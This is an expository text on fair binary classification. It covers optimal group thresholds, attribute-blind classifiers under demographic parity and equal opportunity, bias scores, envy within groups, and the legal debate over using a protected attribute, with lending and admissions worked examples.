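Hardt and colleagues started from a score R and the group label A, and required exact parity. They first proved that the other inputs are unnecessary if R is the true probability η(X,A). Any classifier that uses all the inputs can be replaced by one that draws, for each applicant, a random person from the same group with the same R, and applies the original classifier to that person's inputs. The replacement uses only the applicant's R and A. Since both people repay with probability R, the joint distribution of decision, outcome and group doesn't change, and neither does the error rate or any gap calculated from that distribution.

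This argument does not show that the decision has to be a threshold on R. That step uses each group's ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. For equal opportunity, the bank picks one true positive rate for both groups and reads off the matching threshold from each curve. The cost is a convex function of that rate, so the best rate is easy to find by search. If the curves are continuous, one fixed threshold per group is enough.

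To satisfy equalized odds with one threshold per group, the bank needs a point on both groups' ROC curves, but the curves may meet only at their ends, where the bank approves nobody or everybody. The bank must then randomize between two thresholds for at least one group. Since it can use only combinations of true and false positive rates that both groups can attain, the group whose outcomes the score predicts worst limits the accuracy for everyone.

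They tried this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for four racial groups and a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. These are the profits as a share of the maximum:

| Rule | Profit |
|---|---|
| One score cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The single cut-off earns slightly less than the maximum profit because the score corresponding to an 82% non-default rate differs between groups. Under that cut-off, black people who would not default found it much harder to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage. Default here means being at least 90 days late on any account, which is far more common than defaulting on a particular new loan, so the profit figures are more useful for illustrating how the rules rank than for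 predicting a lender's losses.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that thresholds are optimal. For demographic parity the proof takes one step, because a court that must detain the same share of each group prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest people in each. The proof for predictive equality is longer. Any rule that is not a threshold rule detains some low-risk defendants while releasing riskier ones from the same group. If the court swaps equal numbers of the two, it releases more people who would not have offended than it newly detains, so the false positive rate falls. The court can then detain more high-risk defendants until the rate returns to its original level. It ends up detaining more people who would have committed a violent crime and the same number who would not.

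Their theorem assumes that the risk has a positive density everywhere between 0 and 1, which rules out ties and makes the optimal rule unique. They state it for exact parity but point out that the exchange works equally well when the groups' false positive rates may differ by up to δ, because it leaves each group's rate unchanged. Lipton and colleagues extended the demographic-parity result to limits on the difference or the ratio of the approval rates. Neither paper has a formula for the thresholds.

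For Broward County, Corbett-Davies and colleagues also estimated how much worse group-specific thresholds would perform than a single threshold for everyone if the court still detained 30% of defendants.

| Constraint | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |
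| Equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The third constraint requires thresholds that depend on the number of convictions as well as on race. Its small loss in utility is partly due to the choice of factor. If the court treated every input as a legitimate reason for different rates, the constraint would have no effect.

In 2019, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues gave an explicit formula for equal opportunity in *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification*. They required exact parity and assumed that η(X,a) has no ties within either group and that each group includes some people with an outcome probability of at least 1/2. Using Lagrangian duality, they obtained the two equal-opportunity thresholds above, with a multiplier θ* in place of λ. Finding both thresholds then only requires finding the θ* that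 makes the two groups' true positive rates equal. The 2022 manuscript by Zeng and colleagues gave the demographic-parity thresholds for any tolerance and allowed for ties, and the general theorem in their later paper covers both criteria.

### The four types with the group visible

Suppose the bank in the four-type example sees A, and η still depends only on the type. The groups are equally large, so the thresholds are 0.5 + λ for group 1 and 0.5 − λ for group 0.

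| λ | Approved in group 1 | Approved in group 0 | Group 1's rate | Group 0's rate | Gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | T1, T2 | T1, T2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.3225 |
| Between 0.05 and 0.06 | T1, T2 | T1, T2, T3 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.3425 |
| 0.06 | T1, five sevenths of T2 | T1, T2, T3 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.3485 |

Once λ passes 0.05, group 0's threshold drops below 0.45 and the bank approves the T3 applicants in that group. They are 20% of all applicants, and approving each one adds 0.10 expected mistakes, so the error rate rises by 0.02. At λ = 0.06, group 1's threshold reaches 0.56, and its T2 members are exactly on it. Refusing them all would lower the group's approval rate too far, so the bank approves each with probability 5/7, which brings the rate to 0.40 + 0.35 × 5/7 = 0.65. These refusals affect 5% of all applicants and add 0.12 expected mistakes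 each, so the error rate rises by another 0.006.

The blind rule had an error rate of 0.3775 at zero gap. Equalizing approval rates therefore lowers the blind bank's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points and the aware bank's by 2.6. The aware bank loses less accuracy because it applies each change only to the group where that change narrows the gap. Its predictions of repayment are no better than the blind bank's, since by assumption A contains no extra information about repayment.

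| Change | Added error | Gap closed | Error per unit of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all of T3 (blind) | 0.025 | 0.30 | 0.083 |
| Approve T3 in group 0 only (aware) | 0.020 | 0.40 | 0.050 |
| Refuse all of T2 (blind) | 0.030 | 0.20 | 0.150 |
| Refuse T2 in group 1 only (aware) | 0.021 | 0.35 | 0.060 |

When the blind bank approves T3, a fifth of the people it approves belong to group 1. These approvals add mistakes at the same rate as the others and widen the gap again. Refusing T2 is worse, because 30% of those applicants belong to group 0. With A visible, the fairness weight is 2 or −2 for everyone. The blind weight is the average of those two numbers, weighted by the attribute posterior, and for T2 they partly cancel, leaving 0.8. Hou and Zhang likewise trace the disadvantage of blindness to mistakes in predicting the unseen attribute.

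Seeing the attribute reduces the error rate by a similar amount under equal opportunity. The aware bank reaches equal true positive rates with thresholds of 0.56 and 0.43, approving group 1's T2 members with probability 0.87. Its error rate is 0.345, compared with 0.375 for the best blind rule with equal true positive rates.

In exchange, the aware bank treats people with identical inputs differently. T3 applicants in both groups have a 45% chance of repaying, but only those in group 0 get the loan.

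Seeing A can never raise the lowest attainable error rate, since the bank can ignore it. Lipton and colleagues prove a stronger result for approval rates. If a blind rule and the optimal aware rule approve the same share of each group, the blind rule is less accurate unless the two rules make the same decisions. This is because the aware rule approves the applicants with the highest η(x,a) in each group, and any other choice of the same size is worse. If A also helps to predict the outcome, the aware bank gains further accuracy by ranking people by η(x,a) instead of the average η(x).

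They tested the difference on about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates, so they created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. An unconstrained model trained on these labels admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. A blind classifier trained under a fairness constraint raised this to 77.6% and could go no higher. At the same accuracy, group thresholds reached only 78.3%, but they could reach about 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than 1%. On census data, where the task was to predict who earns over $50,000, the ratio of women's to men's positive rates was 52.9% with group thresholds and 29% with the blind method, again at equal accuracy. The unconstrained model's ratio was 31%, slightly better than the blind method's. The blind method enforces its constraint only approximately,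 so these comparisons probably overstate the disadvantage of blindness itself.

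## Thresholds set by the attribute posterior when the classifier does not see it

To apply the demographic-parity rule, a bank that cannot see an applicant's group needs only the outcome probability η(x) and the attribute posterior q(x). Song and colleagues therefore analyse the rule on a unit square in which each applicant is a point, with q(x) on the horizontal axis and η(x) on the vertical axis. The rule is a line across the square, and the bank approves everyone above it.

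### A line that tilts

Without a fairness constraint, and with both kinds of mistake weighted equally, the line is horizontal at a height of 1/2. A price of λ per unit of gap changes it to

η = 1/2 + λ(q − P(A=1)) / (2P(A=1)P(A=0)).

The slope is proportional to λ. The second term is zero when q equals P(A=1), so the line passes through the point (P(A=1), 1/2) for every λ and pivots there as λ changes. In the four-type example the groups are equally common, so the pivot is at the centre of the square and the slope is 2λ. If group 1 were 10% of applicants, the pivot would be near the left edge, and the same λ would make the line almost three times as steep.

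Suppose the unconstrained rule favours group 1, so that λ is positive and the line rises to the right. Decisions change only in the two wedges between the old line and the new one, where applicants a little above 1/2 lose approval to the right of the pivot and those a little below 1/2 gain it to the left. If horizontal and vertical lines through the pivot divide the square into quarters, an applicant's quarter determines whether their decision can ever change.

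| Quarter | Unconstrained decision | Gap, compared with the opposite decision | As λ rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right: η > 1/2, q > P(A=1) | Approve | Wider | The bank refuses them once the line passes them |
| Lower left: η < 1/2, q < P(A=1) | Refuse | Wider | The bank approves them once the line passes them |
| Upper left: η > 1/2, q < P(A=1) | Approve | Narrower | No change |
| Lower right: η < 1/2, q > P(A=1) | Refuse | Narrower | No change |

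T1 and T2 are in the upper right quarter and T3 and T4 are in the lower left, so every decision in the example can change. At λ = 0.5 the line is the diagonal of the square, and the bank approves applicants who are more likely to repay than to belong to group 1. As λ grows without limit, the line approaches vertical and the probability of repayment stops mattering. The bank has no reason to raise λ that far, because it can already close the gap at λ = 0.15, and beyond λ = 0.5 a gap opens in favour of group 0.

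Each wedge contains members of both groups. In the example, when the gap is zero, 7.5% of all applicants are T2 members of group 0 who lose a loan because of a constraint meant to help group 0. Lipton and colleagues object to this outcome. Another 5% are T3 members of group 1 who gain a loan.

### Two guesses about each applicant

Hou and Zhang's reading of the fairness weight, in which its sign is the best guess of the applicant's group and its size is the confidence in that guess, is easiest to see when the groups are equally common. The weight w(x) is then 2(2q(x)−1), and the bank approves when

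2η(x) − 1 > 2λ(2q(x) − 1).

The left side is the margin by which repayment is more likely than default. The right side is the margin by which group 1 is more likely than group 0, multiplied by 2λ. So the more confidently the bank can guess that someone belongs to group 1, the more confident it must be that they will repay. For T2, the repayment margin is 0.12 and the group margin is 0.4. At λ = 0.2 the bank requires a repayment margin of 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16, so it refuses them.

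If the groups differ in size, the best guess in Hou and Zhang's sense is the one a person would make if both groups were equally common and each kept its own distribution of inputs. Suppose group 1 is 10% of applicants. The earlier applicant with q(x) = 0.3 would have a 79% probability of being in group 1 if the groups were equally common, so the guess is group 1.

In this case, the size of the weight no longer depends only on confidence. The adjusted probability of 79% has a margin of 0.59, but the weight is 2.2, which is 3.8 times the margin. This factor is the frequency of these inputs in group 1 plus their frequency in group 0, each divided by their frequency among all applicants. It is always 2 when the groups are equally common. When one group is a small minority, the factor is larger for inputs typical of that group, so the bank can shift two people's thresholds by different amounts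 even if it could guess their groups with equal confidence.

### The order in which decisions change

As the line tilts, it reaches applicants in order of the slope from the pivot to their point, shallowest first. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, arrive at the same order without the geometric picture, by starting from the unconstrained decisions and looking for the ones to reverse.

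A reversal has a cost and a benefit. The bank refuses T3 applicants and is right 55% of the time. If it approved them it would be right 45% of the time, so each reversal adds 0.10 expected mistakes. In general the cost is |2η(x)−1|, the confidence of the original decision. The benefit is the amount by which the reversal narrows the gap. If the bank had approved the applicant, this is w(x), and if it had refused them, it is −w(x). The bias score is the benefit divided by the cost:

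s(x) = w(x)/|2η(x)−1| for an approval, and −w(x)/|2η(x)−1| for a refusal.

Reversing a decision lowers the penalised total when λ times the reduction in disparity exceeds the increase in error, or λs(x) > 1. The optimal classifier therefore reverses every decision with a score above 1/λ and keeps the rest. Chen and his co-authors subtract group 1's rate from group 0's, so their scores have the opposite sign.

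| Type | Unconstrained decision | Gap closed by reversal, per applicant | Confidence | Bias score | λ at which the decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3 | Refuse | 1.2 | 0.10 | 12 | 0.083 |
| T2 | Approve | 0.8 | 0.12 | 6.67 | 0.15 |
| T1 | Approve | 1.2 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.50 |
| T4 | Refuse | 0.8 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 0.75 |

The last column is the reciprocal of the score, and it matches the error per unit of gap calculated earlier for each type. An applicant in the upper left quarter, with a 60% chance of repaying and q(x) = 0.3, has a score of −4. The bank would not reverse that approval for any positive λ, because doing so would both add mistakes and widen the gap.

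The weights of T1 and T3 are equally large, but T3's score is six times as high because the bank is much less sure of its decision. Chen and colleagues consider this property sensible. They cite research on university admissions which found that when a university narrows its gender gap, the applicants who are disadvantaged are typically those of borderline academic ability.

They also present the score as a measure of bias in the treatment of an individual, which is harder to accept. Suppose someone has a 50.1% chance of repaying and a 51% chance of belonging to group 1. Their weight is 0.04 and the confidence is 0.002, so the score is 20 and the bank reverses this decision before any in the table. Yet the approval was nearly a coin toss, and the inputs contained almost no information about the group. A high score means that reversing the decision loses little accuracy for the amount of the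 gap it closes, but it is poor evidence that the bank wronged anybody.

The theorem assumes that the scores have a continuous distribution, which rules out ties. Under a single constraint, tightening the tolerance adds reversals without undoing any. Under equalized odds, where each applicant has two scores, tightening the tolerance can undo some earlier reversals.

### When the inputs reveal nothing about the group, or everything

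If X is independent of A, then q(x) = P(A=1) for everyone, so all the points lie on the vertical line through the pivot, and tilting the boundary moves none of them across it. The fairness weight is zero everywhere, so every blind classifier approves the same share of each group, and the constraint does not bind even at a tolerance of zero.

del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, try to create this situation deliberately. They transform the inputs, using a different transformation for each group, until both groups have the same distribution. Any classifier that uses only the transformed inputs then satisfies demographic parity. The method requires the group at the time of the transformation, so the whole procedure is not blind, and the transformed inputs can contain less information about the outcome.

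At the other extreme, the inputs determine the group. Every q(x) is then 0 or 1, and all the points lie on the left and right edges of the square. The line crosses these edges at heights of

1/2 − λ/(2P(A=0)) and 1/2 + λ/(2P(A=1)),

which are the two group thresholds of the attribute-aware rule. Menon and Williamson obtain the aware rule in just this way, by treating the attribute as one of the inputs, and Yang and colleagues do the same for several attributes at once. A bank that never asks for an applicant's sex but uses first names as an input is close to this extreme. It applies something very near to group thresholds without having recorded a group.

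Most banks are somewhere in between. Because the boundary is straight, the blind threshold at a given λ is the average of the two group thresholds, weighted by the attribute posterior. For example, T2's threshold of 0.58 at λ = 0.2 is a weighted average of the group thresholds 0.7 and 0.3.

However, the blind bank usually needs a larger λ (0.15 in the example, compared with 0.06 for the aware bank), because its applicants are closer to the pivot, where a given tilt moves the threshold less. The bank can therefore gain from an extra input that helps predict the group, even if it does not help predict repayment, because the input spreads the points out horizontally.

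As the inputs become less informative about the group, the constraint becomes harmless only if the gap shrinks to within the tolerance. Suppose half of all applicants are certain to repay and the other half are certain to default. The groups are equally common, and group 1 makes up 50.5% of those who would repay and 49.5% of those who would default. The unconstrained rule makes no mistakes and has a gap of one percentage point.

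If the tolerance is half a percentage point, the blind bank has to make the wrong decision for a quarter of all applicants. It could, for instance, refuse half of the people who are certain to repay. Each refusal lowers both groups' approval rates almost equally, so the bank needs a very large number of refusals to narrow the gap slightly. An aware bank could instead refuse 0.5% of group 1. Its error rate would then be 0.25% of all applicants, a hundredth of the blind bank's.

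The multiplier λ shows the same contrast in this case, at 50 for the blind bank and 0.5 for the aware bank. Sharma and colleagues prove that an aware bank under demographic parity never needs a λ larger than the larger group's share of applicants, which here is 0.5. For blind classifiers, Hou and Zhang prove only that λ is at most 1/δ, and they show that it is of that order for some distributions. With δ = 0.005, this limit is 200, four times the blind bank's λ.

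### The largest gap a blind classifier can have

The demographic-parity gap is E[w(X)f(X)], with f(x) between 0 and 1. It is largest when the bank approves everyone with a positive weight and nobody with a negative one. The weight averages zero over all applicants, so its positive and negative parts are equally large, and the largest gap is half the average size of the weight:

max G(f) = E|w(X)|/2.

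Statisticians call this quantity the total variation distance between the two groups' input distributions. *FairSHAP* (2025), a paper on modifying training data to make classifiers fairer, gives the standard definition. The distance is the largest absolute difference, over all sets of inputs, between the probability that a member of group 1 has inputs in the set and the same probability for group 0. A blind classifier that does not randomise defines one such set, the inputs that the bank approves, and its gap is the difference for that set. Randomising cannot increase the largest possible gap.

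In the four-type example, the distance is (1.2 + 0.8 + 1.2 + 0.8)/4/2 = 0.50. The set {T1, T2} attains it, since these types make up 75% of group 1 and 25% of group 0. The unconstrained rule approves exactly these types, so it has the largest gap possible for a blind classifier.

The bound can also be stated in terms of guessing the group from the inputs. The balanced error of a guess is the average of its error rates in the two groups. Del Barrio and colleagues prove that the lowest possible balanced error is (1 − total variation)/2, which is 0.25 in the example. Menon and Williamson's identity states that the gap is one minus twice the balanced error, which gives the bound above. The blind classifier with the largest gap therefore has the lowest possible balanced error when used to guess the group, even if the bank built it to predict something else.

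The bound does not depend on who repays, so an auditor who has only inputs and group labels can estimate it before the bank has built a classifier. If a model predicts the group with a balanced error of 0.3, that model is itself a blind classifier with a gap of at least 0.4. If the auditor's model fails to predict the group, the failure is weaker evidence that no blind classifier has a large gap, since a better model might succeed.

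Menon and Williamson tried a version of this audit for the ratio of approval rates on a German credit dataset, where the sensitive attribute was being over 25. They trained models of varying quality to predict the attribute and checked whether they could use a cost-weighted error to identify the models with a ratio of at least 0.8. This test was correct for every model, which follows from the algebra.

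A limit on the difference between approval rates also limits their ratio, but how tightly depends on how many people the bank approves. If a is the lower of the two approval rates, del Barrio and colleagues' result implies that the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is at least

1/(1 + total variation/a).

If the total variation distance is 0.1 and a bank approves 40% of the less favoured group, the ratio of the two groups' approval rates is at least 0.8, whatever classifier the bank uses. If the bank approves only 5% of that group, the lower bound on the ratio falls to one third.

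A large total variation distance does not mean that the unconstrained rule has a large gap. Approvals in the upper left quarter of the square and refusals in the lower right work against the others. For a gap in favour of group 1, the unconstrained gap is

E|w(X)|/2 − (the average of |w(X)| over all applicants, counting only these two quarters).

Menon and Williamson prove a more general version, in which the subtracted term measures how much an applicant's outcome probability and attribute posterior fall on opposite sides of their respective thresholds. This never happens in the example. If T3 applicants had a 55% chance of repaying instead of 45%, the bank would approve them even without a constraint, and the gap would be 0.50 − 1.2/4 = 0.20. A constraint with a tolerance of 0.20 or more would then not change any decisions.

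### Why equal opportunity needs a different posterior

Under equal opportunity, only decisions on people who would repay count towards the gap, so the bank needs r(x), the attribute posterior among those people. q(x) also covers people who would default, and they may be split between the groups quite differently. Since r(x) = q(x)η(x,1)/η(x), r(x) is larger than q(x) when members of group 1 with inputs x repay more often than the average person with those inputs.

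The two posteriors can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose half of applicants are type U and half are type V, with equal numbers from the two groups in each type. The inputs predict repayment well in group 1 but are slightly misleading in group 0.

| Type | Repayment rate in group 1 | Repayment rate in group 0 | η | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| V | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

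In each group, 55% would repay. The unconstrained rule approves U and refuses V, so it approves half of each group and has no demographic-parity gap. No blind classifier could have one, because q(x) is the same for both types. But the bank approves 82% of the people in group 1 who would repay and only 45% of those in group 0. A bank that used q(x) in place of r(x) would calculate a fairness weight of zero for everyone and leave this gap of 36 percentage points unchanged.

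With r(x), the weights are 0.73 for U and −0.73 for V. Dividing the confidence of each decision by the size of its weight gives λ = 0.55 for U and 0.275 for V, so the decision for V changes first. Once the bank approves V as well, both true positive rates are 100%, and the error rate rises from 35% to 45%. The total variation bound also applies here if the bank compares the groups' input distributions among people who would repay. That distance is 0.36, the same as the unconstrained gap, whereas the distance among all applicants is zero.

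In a square with r(x) on the horizontal axis, the equal-opportunity boundary is a curve instead of a straight line. It pivots around the point at height 1/2 where r(x) equals group 1's share of the people who would repay, and it never reaches the bottom of the square.

Yang and colleagues handle both criteria with one formula, which uses an applicant's probability of each combination of group and outcome. Under demographic parity, the bank adds the probabilities of the two outcomes within each group, which leaves only the probability of each group. Under equal opportunity, it keeps only the combinations in which the applicant repays. Chen and colleagues' bias score for equal opportunity also uses the joint probability P(A=a, Y=1 | X=x), which is η(x)r(x) for group 1. To estimate this probability, the bank needs past cases that record the outcome as well as the group and the inputs, whereas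 q(x) requires only the group and the inputs.

Conversely, if the distribution of inputs is the same in both groups for people who would repay and differs only for those who would default, r(x) is constant while q(x) varies. No blind classifier can then have an equal-opportunity gap, but a demographic-parity constraint may still force the bank to change its decisions.

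## Unequal treatment within groups and the dispute over inferred attributes

At λ = 0.2, the blind bank in the four-type example refuses T2 applicants, who have a 56% chance of repaying, and approves T3 applicants, who have a 45% chance. If a T2 applicant and a T3 applicant are both in group 1, the one less likely to repay gets the loan, even though the constraint concerns differences between groups. Four in five people with T3's inputs belong to group 0, so the bank lowers the threshold for everyone with those inputs, including the fifth who are in group 1.

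This also happens in group 0. If we draw two members of group 0 at random, there is a 12% chance that one is a refused T2 applicant and the other an approved T3 applicant. In group 1 the chance is 7%.

This reordering accounts for nearly all the accuracy that the bank loses by being blind. The blind rule approves half of each group, with an error rate of 0.3775. A bank that saw the group and also approved half of each could pick the half most likely to repay. It would approve all of T1 and two sevenths of T2 in group 1, and all of T1 and T2 and five eighths of T3 in group 0. Its error rate would be 0.35. The best aware rule, which approves 65% of each group, has an error rate of 0.3485. So approving the wrong people within each group accounts for 2.75 of the 2.9 percentage points between the blind rule and the best aware rule.

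The blind bank cannot escape the problem by giving up some accuracy. To keep applicants in order of η, it would have to approve T1 at least as often as T2, T2 at least as often as T3, and T3 at least as often as T4. Writing f₁ to f₄ for the four approval probabilities, the gap is

0.3(f₁ − f₃) + 0.2(f₂ − f₄).

If the bank keeps the order, neither bracket can be negative. The gap is then zero only when both brackets are zero, which makes all four probabilities equal. So the only blind rules that keep the order and make the gap zero are lotteries in which every applicant has the same chance, and these are wrong about half the time.

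### When the optimal blind rule creates envy

In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, Divol and Gaucher (2024) prove that the example of the four types is not exceptional. They consider two members of the same group, the first of whom the unconstrained rule would approve and the second of whom it would refuse. If the fair classifier refuses the first and approves the second, the first has reason to envy the second. A classifier is envy-free within groups if such pairs have probability zero.

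Their result concerns the optimal blind classifier under exact demographic parity. At least one of these descriptions must be true of it:

- It approves everyone whom the unconstrained rule approves, so the constraint only adds approvals.
- It refuses everyone whom the unconstrained rule refuses, so the constraint only removes approvals.
- It is not envy-free within groups.

The theorem has two conditions. First, q(x) must lie strictly between 0 and 1 for every input, so that nobody's inputs reveal their group with certainty. Second, among people with a nonzero fairness weight, η(X) must have zero probability of equaling any given function of that weight. This continuity condition excludes populations made up of a few types, so the four-type example illustrates the theorem but does not satisfy its conditions. It also excludes Menon and Williamson's case in which η and q are the same function.

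To prove this, suppose that closing the gap requires a positive λ. Then everyone who loses an approval has a positive weight, and everyone who gains one has a negative weight. If neither of the first two descriptions is true, each of these sets makes up a positive share of the population. Because q(x) is never 0 or 1, each set contains members of both groups. So if two people are drawn at random from the same group, whichever group it is, there is a positive chance that one loses an approval and the other gains one.

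The argument depends on the condition on q(x). If the inputs revealed the group, all the losers would be in group 1 and all the gainers in group 0, so nobody would envy a member of their own group.

A loose tolerance can also prevent envy. At λ = 0.1, the bank in the example has started approving T3 without any new refusals, which leaves a gap of 20 percentage points. Envy begins at λ = 0.15, when the bank starts refusing T2.

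Envy-freeness is a weaker requirement than rational ordering, which means that the bank never refuses an applicant while approving someone in the same group who is less likely to repay. Suppose a few applicants have a 48% chance of repaying and q(x) = 0.7. At λ = 0.1 their threshold is 0.54, so the bank refuses them while approving T3 applicants, who have a 45% chance. This is not envy under Divol and Gaucher's definition, because the unconstrained rule would have refused both. They also prove a stronger result for scores. If nobody's inputs reveal their group, a blind score that satisfies demographic parity can preserve the order within groups only if η(x) already satisfies demographic parity.

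### Acting as if the guess were the group

Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023), in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, had already derived the optimal blind classifier under demographic parity for any number of groups. They describe it as predicting the attribute to set the threshold. For two groups, they make this description exact by constructing an artificial population in which the inputs determine the group. They prove that the best aware rule for that population is the best blind rule for the real one.

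For each of the four types, the construction subtracts the type's share of group 0 from its share of group 1. Types with a positive difference form the new group 1, types with a negative difference form the new group 0, and the size of the difference sets each type's share of its new group. The construction also adjusts the outcome probability by dividing the margin η(x) − 1/2 by the size of the fairness weight and multiplying it by the total variation distance, which is 0.5 here.

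| Type | Share of group 1 minus share of group 0 | New group | Share of new group | Adjusted outcome probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.30 | 1 | 60% | 0.625 |
| T2 | 0.20 | 1 | 40% | 0.538 |
| T3 | −0.30 | 0 | 60% | 0.479 |
| T4 | −0.20 | 0 | 40% | 0.313 |

An aware bank in this artificial population could use thresholds of 0.55 for the new group 1 and 0.45 for the new group 0. It would approve T1 and T3, and so 60% of each new group, which are the same decisions the blind bank makes at λ = 0.2. The blind bank acts as though everyone with T1's or T2's inputs were in group 1 and everyone else in group 0.

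The adjustment is necessary because, as Gaucher and her co-authors warn, a bank cannot simply apply the ordinary aware rule using each applicant's most likely group. In the example, the aware rule has thresholds of 0.56 and 0.44 and approves five sevenths of the applicants exactly at 0.56. If the bank used guessed groups instead of real ones, the rule would approve 75% of group 1 and 61% of group 0.

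### Experiments with blind training

Both theorems explain a pattern that Lipton and colleagues had found in experiments on "disparate learning processes", training methods that use A to limit the gap but produce a classifier that does not receive A.

1. If the other inputs determine the attribute, a sufficiently flexible method can reproduce any rule that uses the attribute directly. When a = g(x) for some function g, the rule f(x,a) is the same as f(x,g(x)), which takes only x.
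2. If the other inputs reveal the attribute only in part, the method discriminates within groups on the basis of irrelevant features and can harm members of the group it is supposed to help.
3. The method gives a worse trade-off between accuracy and the gap than group thresholds do.

They support the second claim with a simulation of hiring. It has 2,000 candidates, about half of them women, and uses 70% of them for training and the rest for testing. The men average 11 years of work experience and the women 5, and the women have longer hair. Past employers looked only at experience, and a candidate with 10.2 years had an even chance of being hired. Lipton and his co-authors then trained a blind classifier to equalise the hiring rates, using a method Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues published in 2017.

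The classifier hired women at 105% of the men's rate by giving weight to hair length. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom past employers would have hired with a probability of about 99%, and accepted some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them the job. In this simulation η(x) depends only on experience, so hair length can improve the rule only through q(x).

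Lipton and his co-authors concede that few employers would put hair length into a hiring model. Their admissions data had ordinary inputs, such as country of origin, areas of interest and test scores. These inputs were weak evidence of sex. A model trained to predict sex from them ranked a random woman and a random man correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, the blind method changed decisions in the predicted pattern, mostly for applicants close to the admission threshold. Applicants whose data resembled men's tended to lose their places, while those whose data resembled women's tended to gain them. In the test half of the data, 5 of the 43 applicants who lost a place were women, and many of those who gained one were men.

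Five women is a small number, and Lipton and his co-authors had themselves introduced the bias against women. The experiment is good evidence that the harm occurs with realistic inputs, but it gives little indication of how common the harm is.

They compared the methods on five public datasets, including the census data on income. The table gives the rate of positive predictions for the group with the lower positive rate in the data, as a percentage of the other group's rate, so 100% is parity. The last column gives this ratio with accuracy held at the blind method's level.

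| Prediction (sensitive attribute) | Accuracy, unconstrained and blind | Ratio, unconstrained | Ratio, blind | Ratio, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 (sex) | 0.85, 0.85 | 31% | 29% | 52.9% |
| Customer subscribes (marital status) | 0.89, 0.89 | 82% | 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit card default (sex) | 0.82, 0.74 | 88% | 85% | 100.0% |
| Employee leaves (marital status) | 0.87, 0.86 | 65% | 69% | 100.4% |
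| Customer leaves (marital status) | 0.80, 0.79 | 49% | 84% | 100.2% |

Group thresholds came closer to parity on every dataset. On the credit data, the blind method reduced both accuracy and the ratio, which Lipton and his co-authors attributed to the approximation it uses. In the last three rows, a positive prediction is not something people want, so these datasets show the trade-off but not whom a correction would help.

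### Whether a blind rule is really blind

Lipton and his co-authors conclude that blindness of this kind can meet the technical requirement while defeating its purpose. They argue that if the inputs determine the group, f(x,g(x)) should be as legally suspect as f(x,a). They add that imposing a fairness constraint on a blind classifier gives practitioners a reason to collect inputs that predict the group but are irrelevant to the outcome. Divol and Gaucher likewise say that the optimal blind rule implements disparate treatment indirectly.

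On this view, it is better to use A openly. Group thresholds are more accurate and preserve the ranking within each group. They are also easier to debate, because a policymaker can judge whether the difference between two thresholds is acceptable, whereas a training method's tuning parameter means little to anyone outside the project. Group thresholds also let the bank leave its estimates of η unchanged and apply the correction only when it makes decisions. Training under a constraint distorts those estimates, which makes it unclear what the model's output measures.

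The uniqueness of the optimal rule strengthens this case. Divol and Gaucher prove that, under their continuity condition, all optimal blind rules agree on everyone, except possibly people who are exactly on the unconstrained threshold and whose weight is zero. One bank could estimate q(x) for every applicant and move the thresholds accordingly, while another could train a blind classifier under a parity constraint without ever calculating q(x). If both reach the optimum, they make the same decisions. Anyone who objects only to the first bank must therefore object to how it arrived at the rule.

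Divol and Gaucher call the optimal blind rule's reliance on q(x) potentially undesirable, but they still consider the blind setting crucial in practice, because the law may prohibit using the attribute or the attribute may be missing when the bank decides. Gaucher and her co-authors also mention ethical reasons. For instance, applicants may have agreed to give their ethnicity for a fairness audit, but not for use in the decision on their own loan.

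There is also a legal argument that a blind rule differs in kind from an aware one. Blind methods assume that a designer may use A in training even where using it as an input would be unlawful. Lipton and his co-authors, who are skeptical of these methods, acknowledge that this assumption is consistent with *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 US Supreme Court case. New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few black candidates had passed. The court held that the city had discriminated by race, but it still allowed employers to consider how to make a test fair to all races before giving it. Choosing a classifier before anyone applies is more like designing a test than discarding its results.

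The two rules do differ in kind. Changing an applicant's group while keeping their inputs the same would change the decision for T3 applicants under the aware rule, but for no one under the blind rule.

Both sides can claim consistency, because the blind rule treats people with the same inputs alike and the aware rule ranks members of the same group by merit. In the four-type example, a bank that wants both kinds of consistency and a gap of zero has to hold a lottery. The accuracy results favour the aware rule but do not determine which kind of consistency matters more. Lipton and his co-authors concede that open group thresholds may correct for past discrimination in one setting and may be a form of discrimination in another.

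### Incentives, and the alternative of no correction

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, object to blind correction because of how it might affect later applicants. In the admissions data, an applicant's subfield of computer science is evidence of their sex, so a blind method favours applicants in subfields that already have many women, such as human-computer interaction, and penalises applicants in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. A correction meant to help women therefore leaves a woman who applies to study machine learning worse off. Over time, this would give women a reason to apply where they are already well represented.

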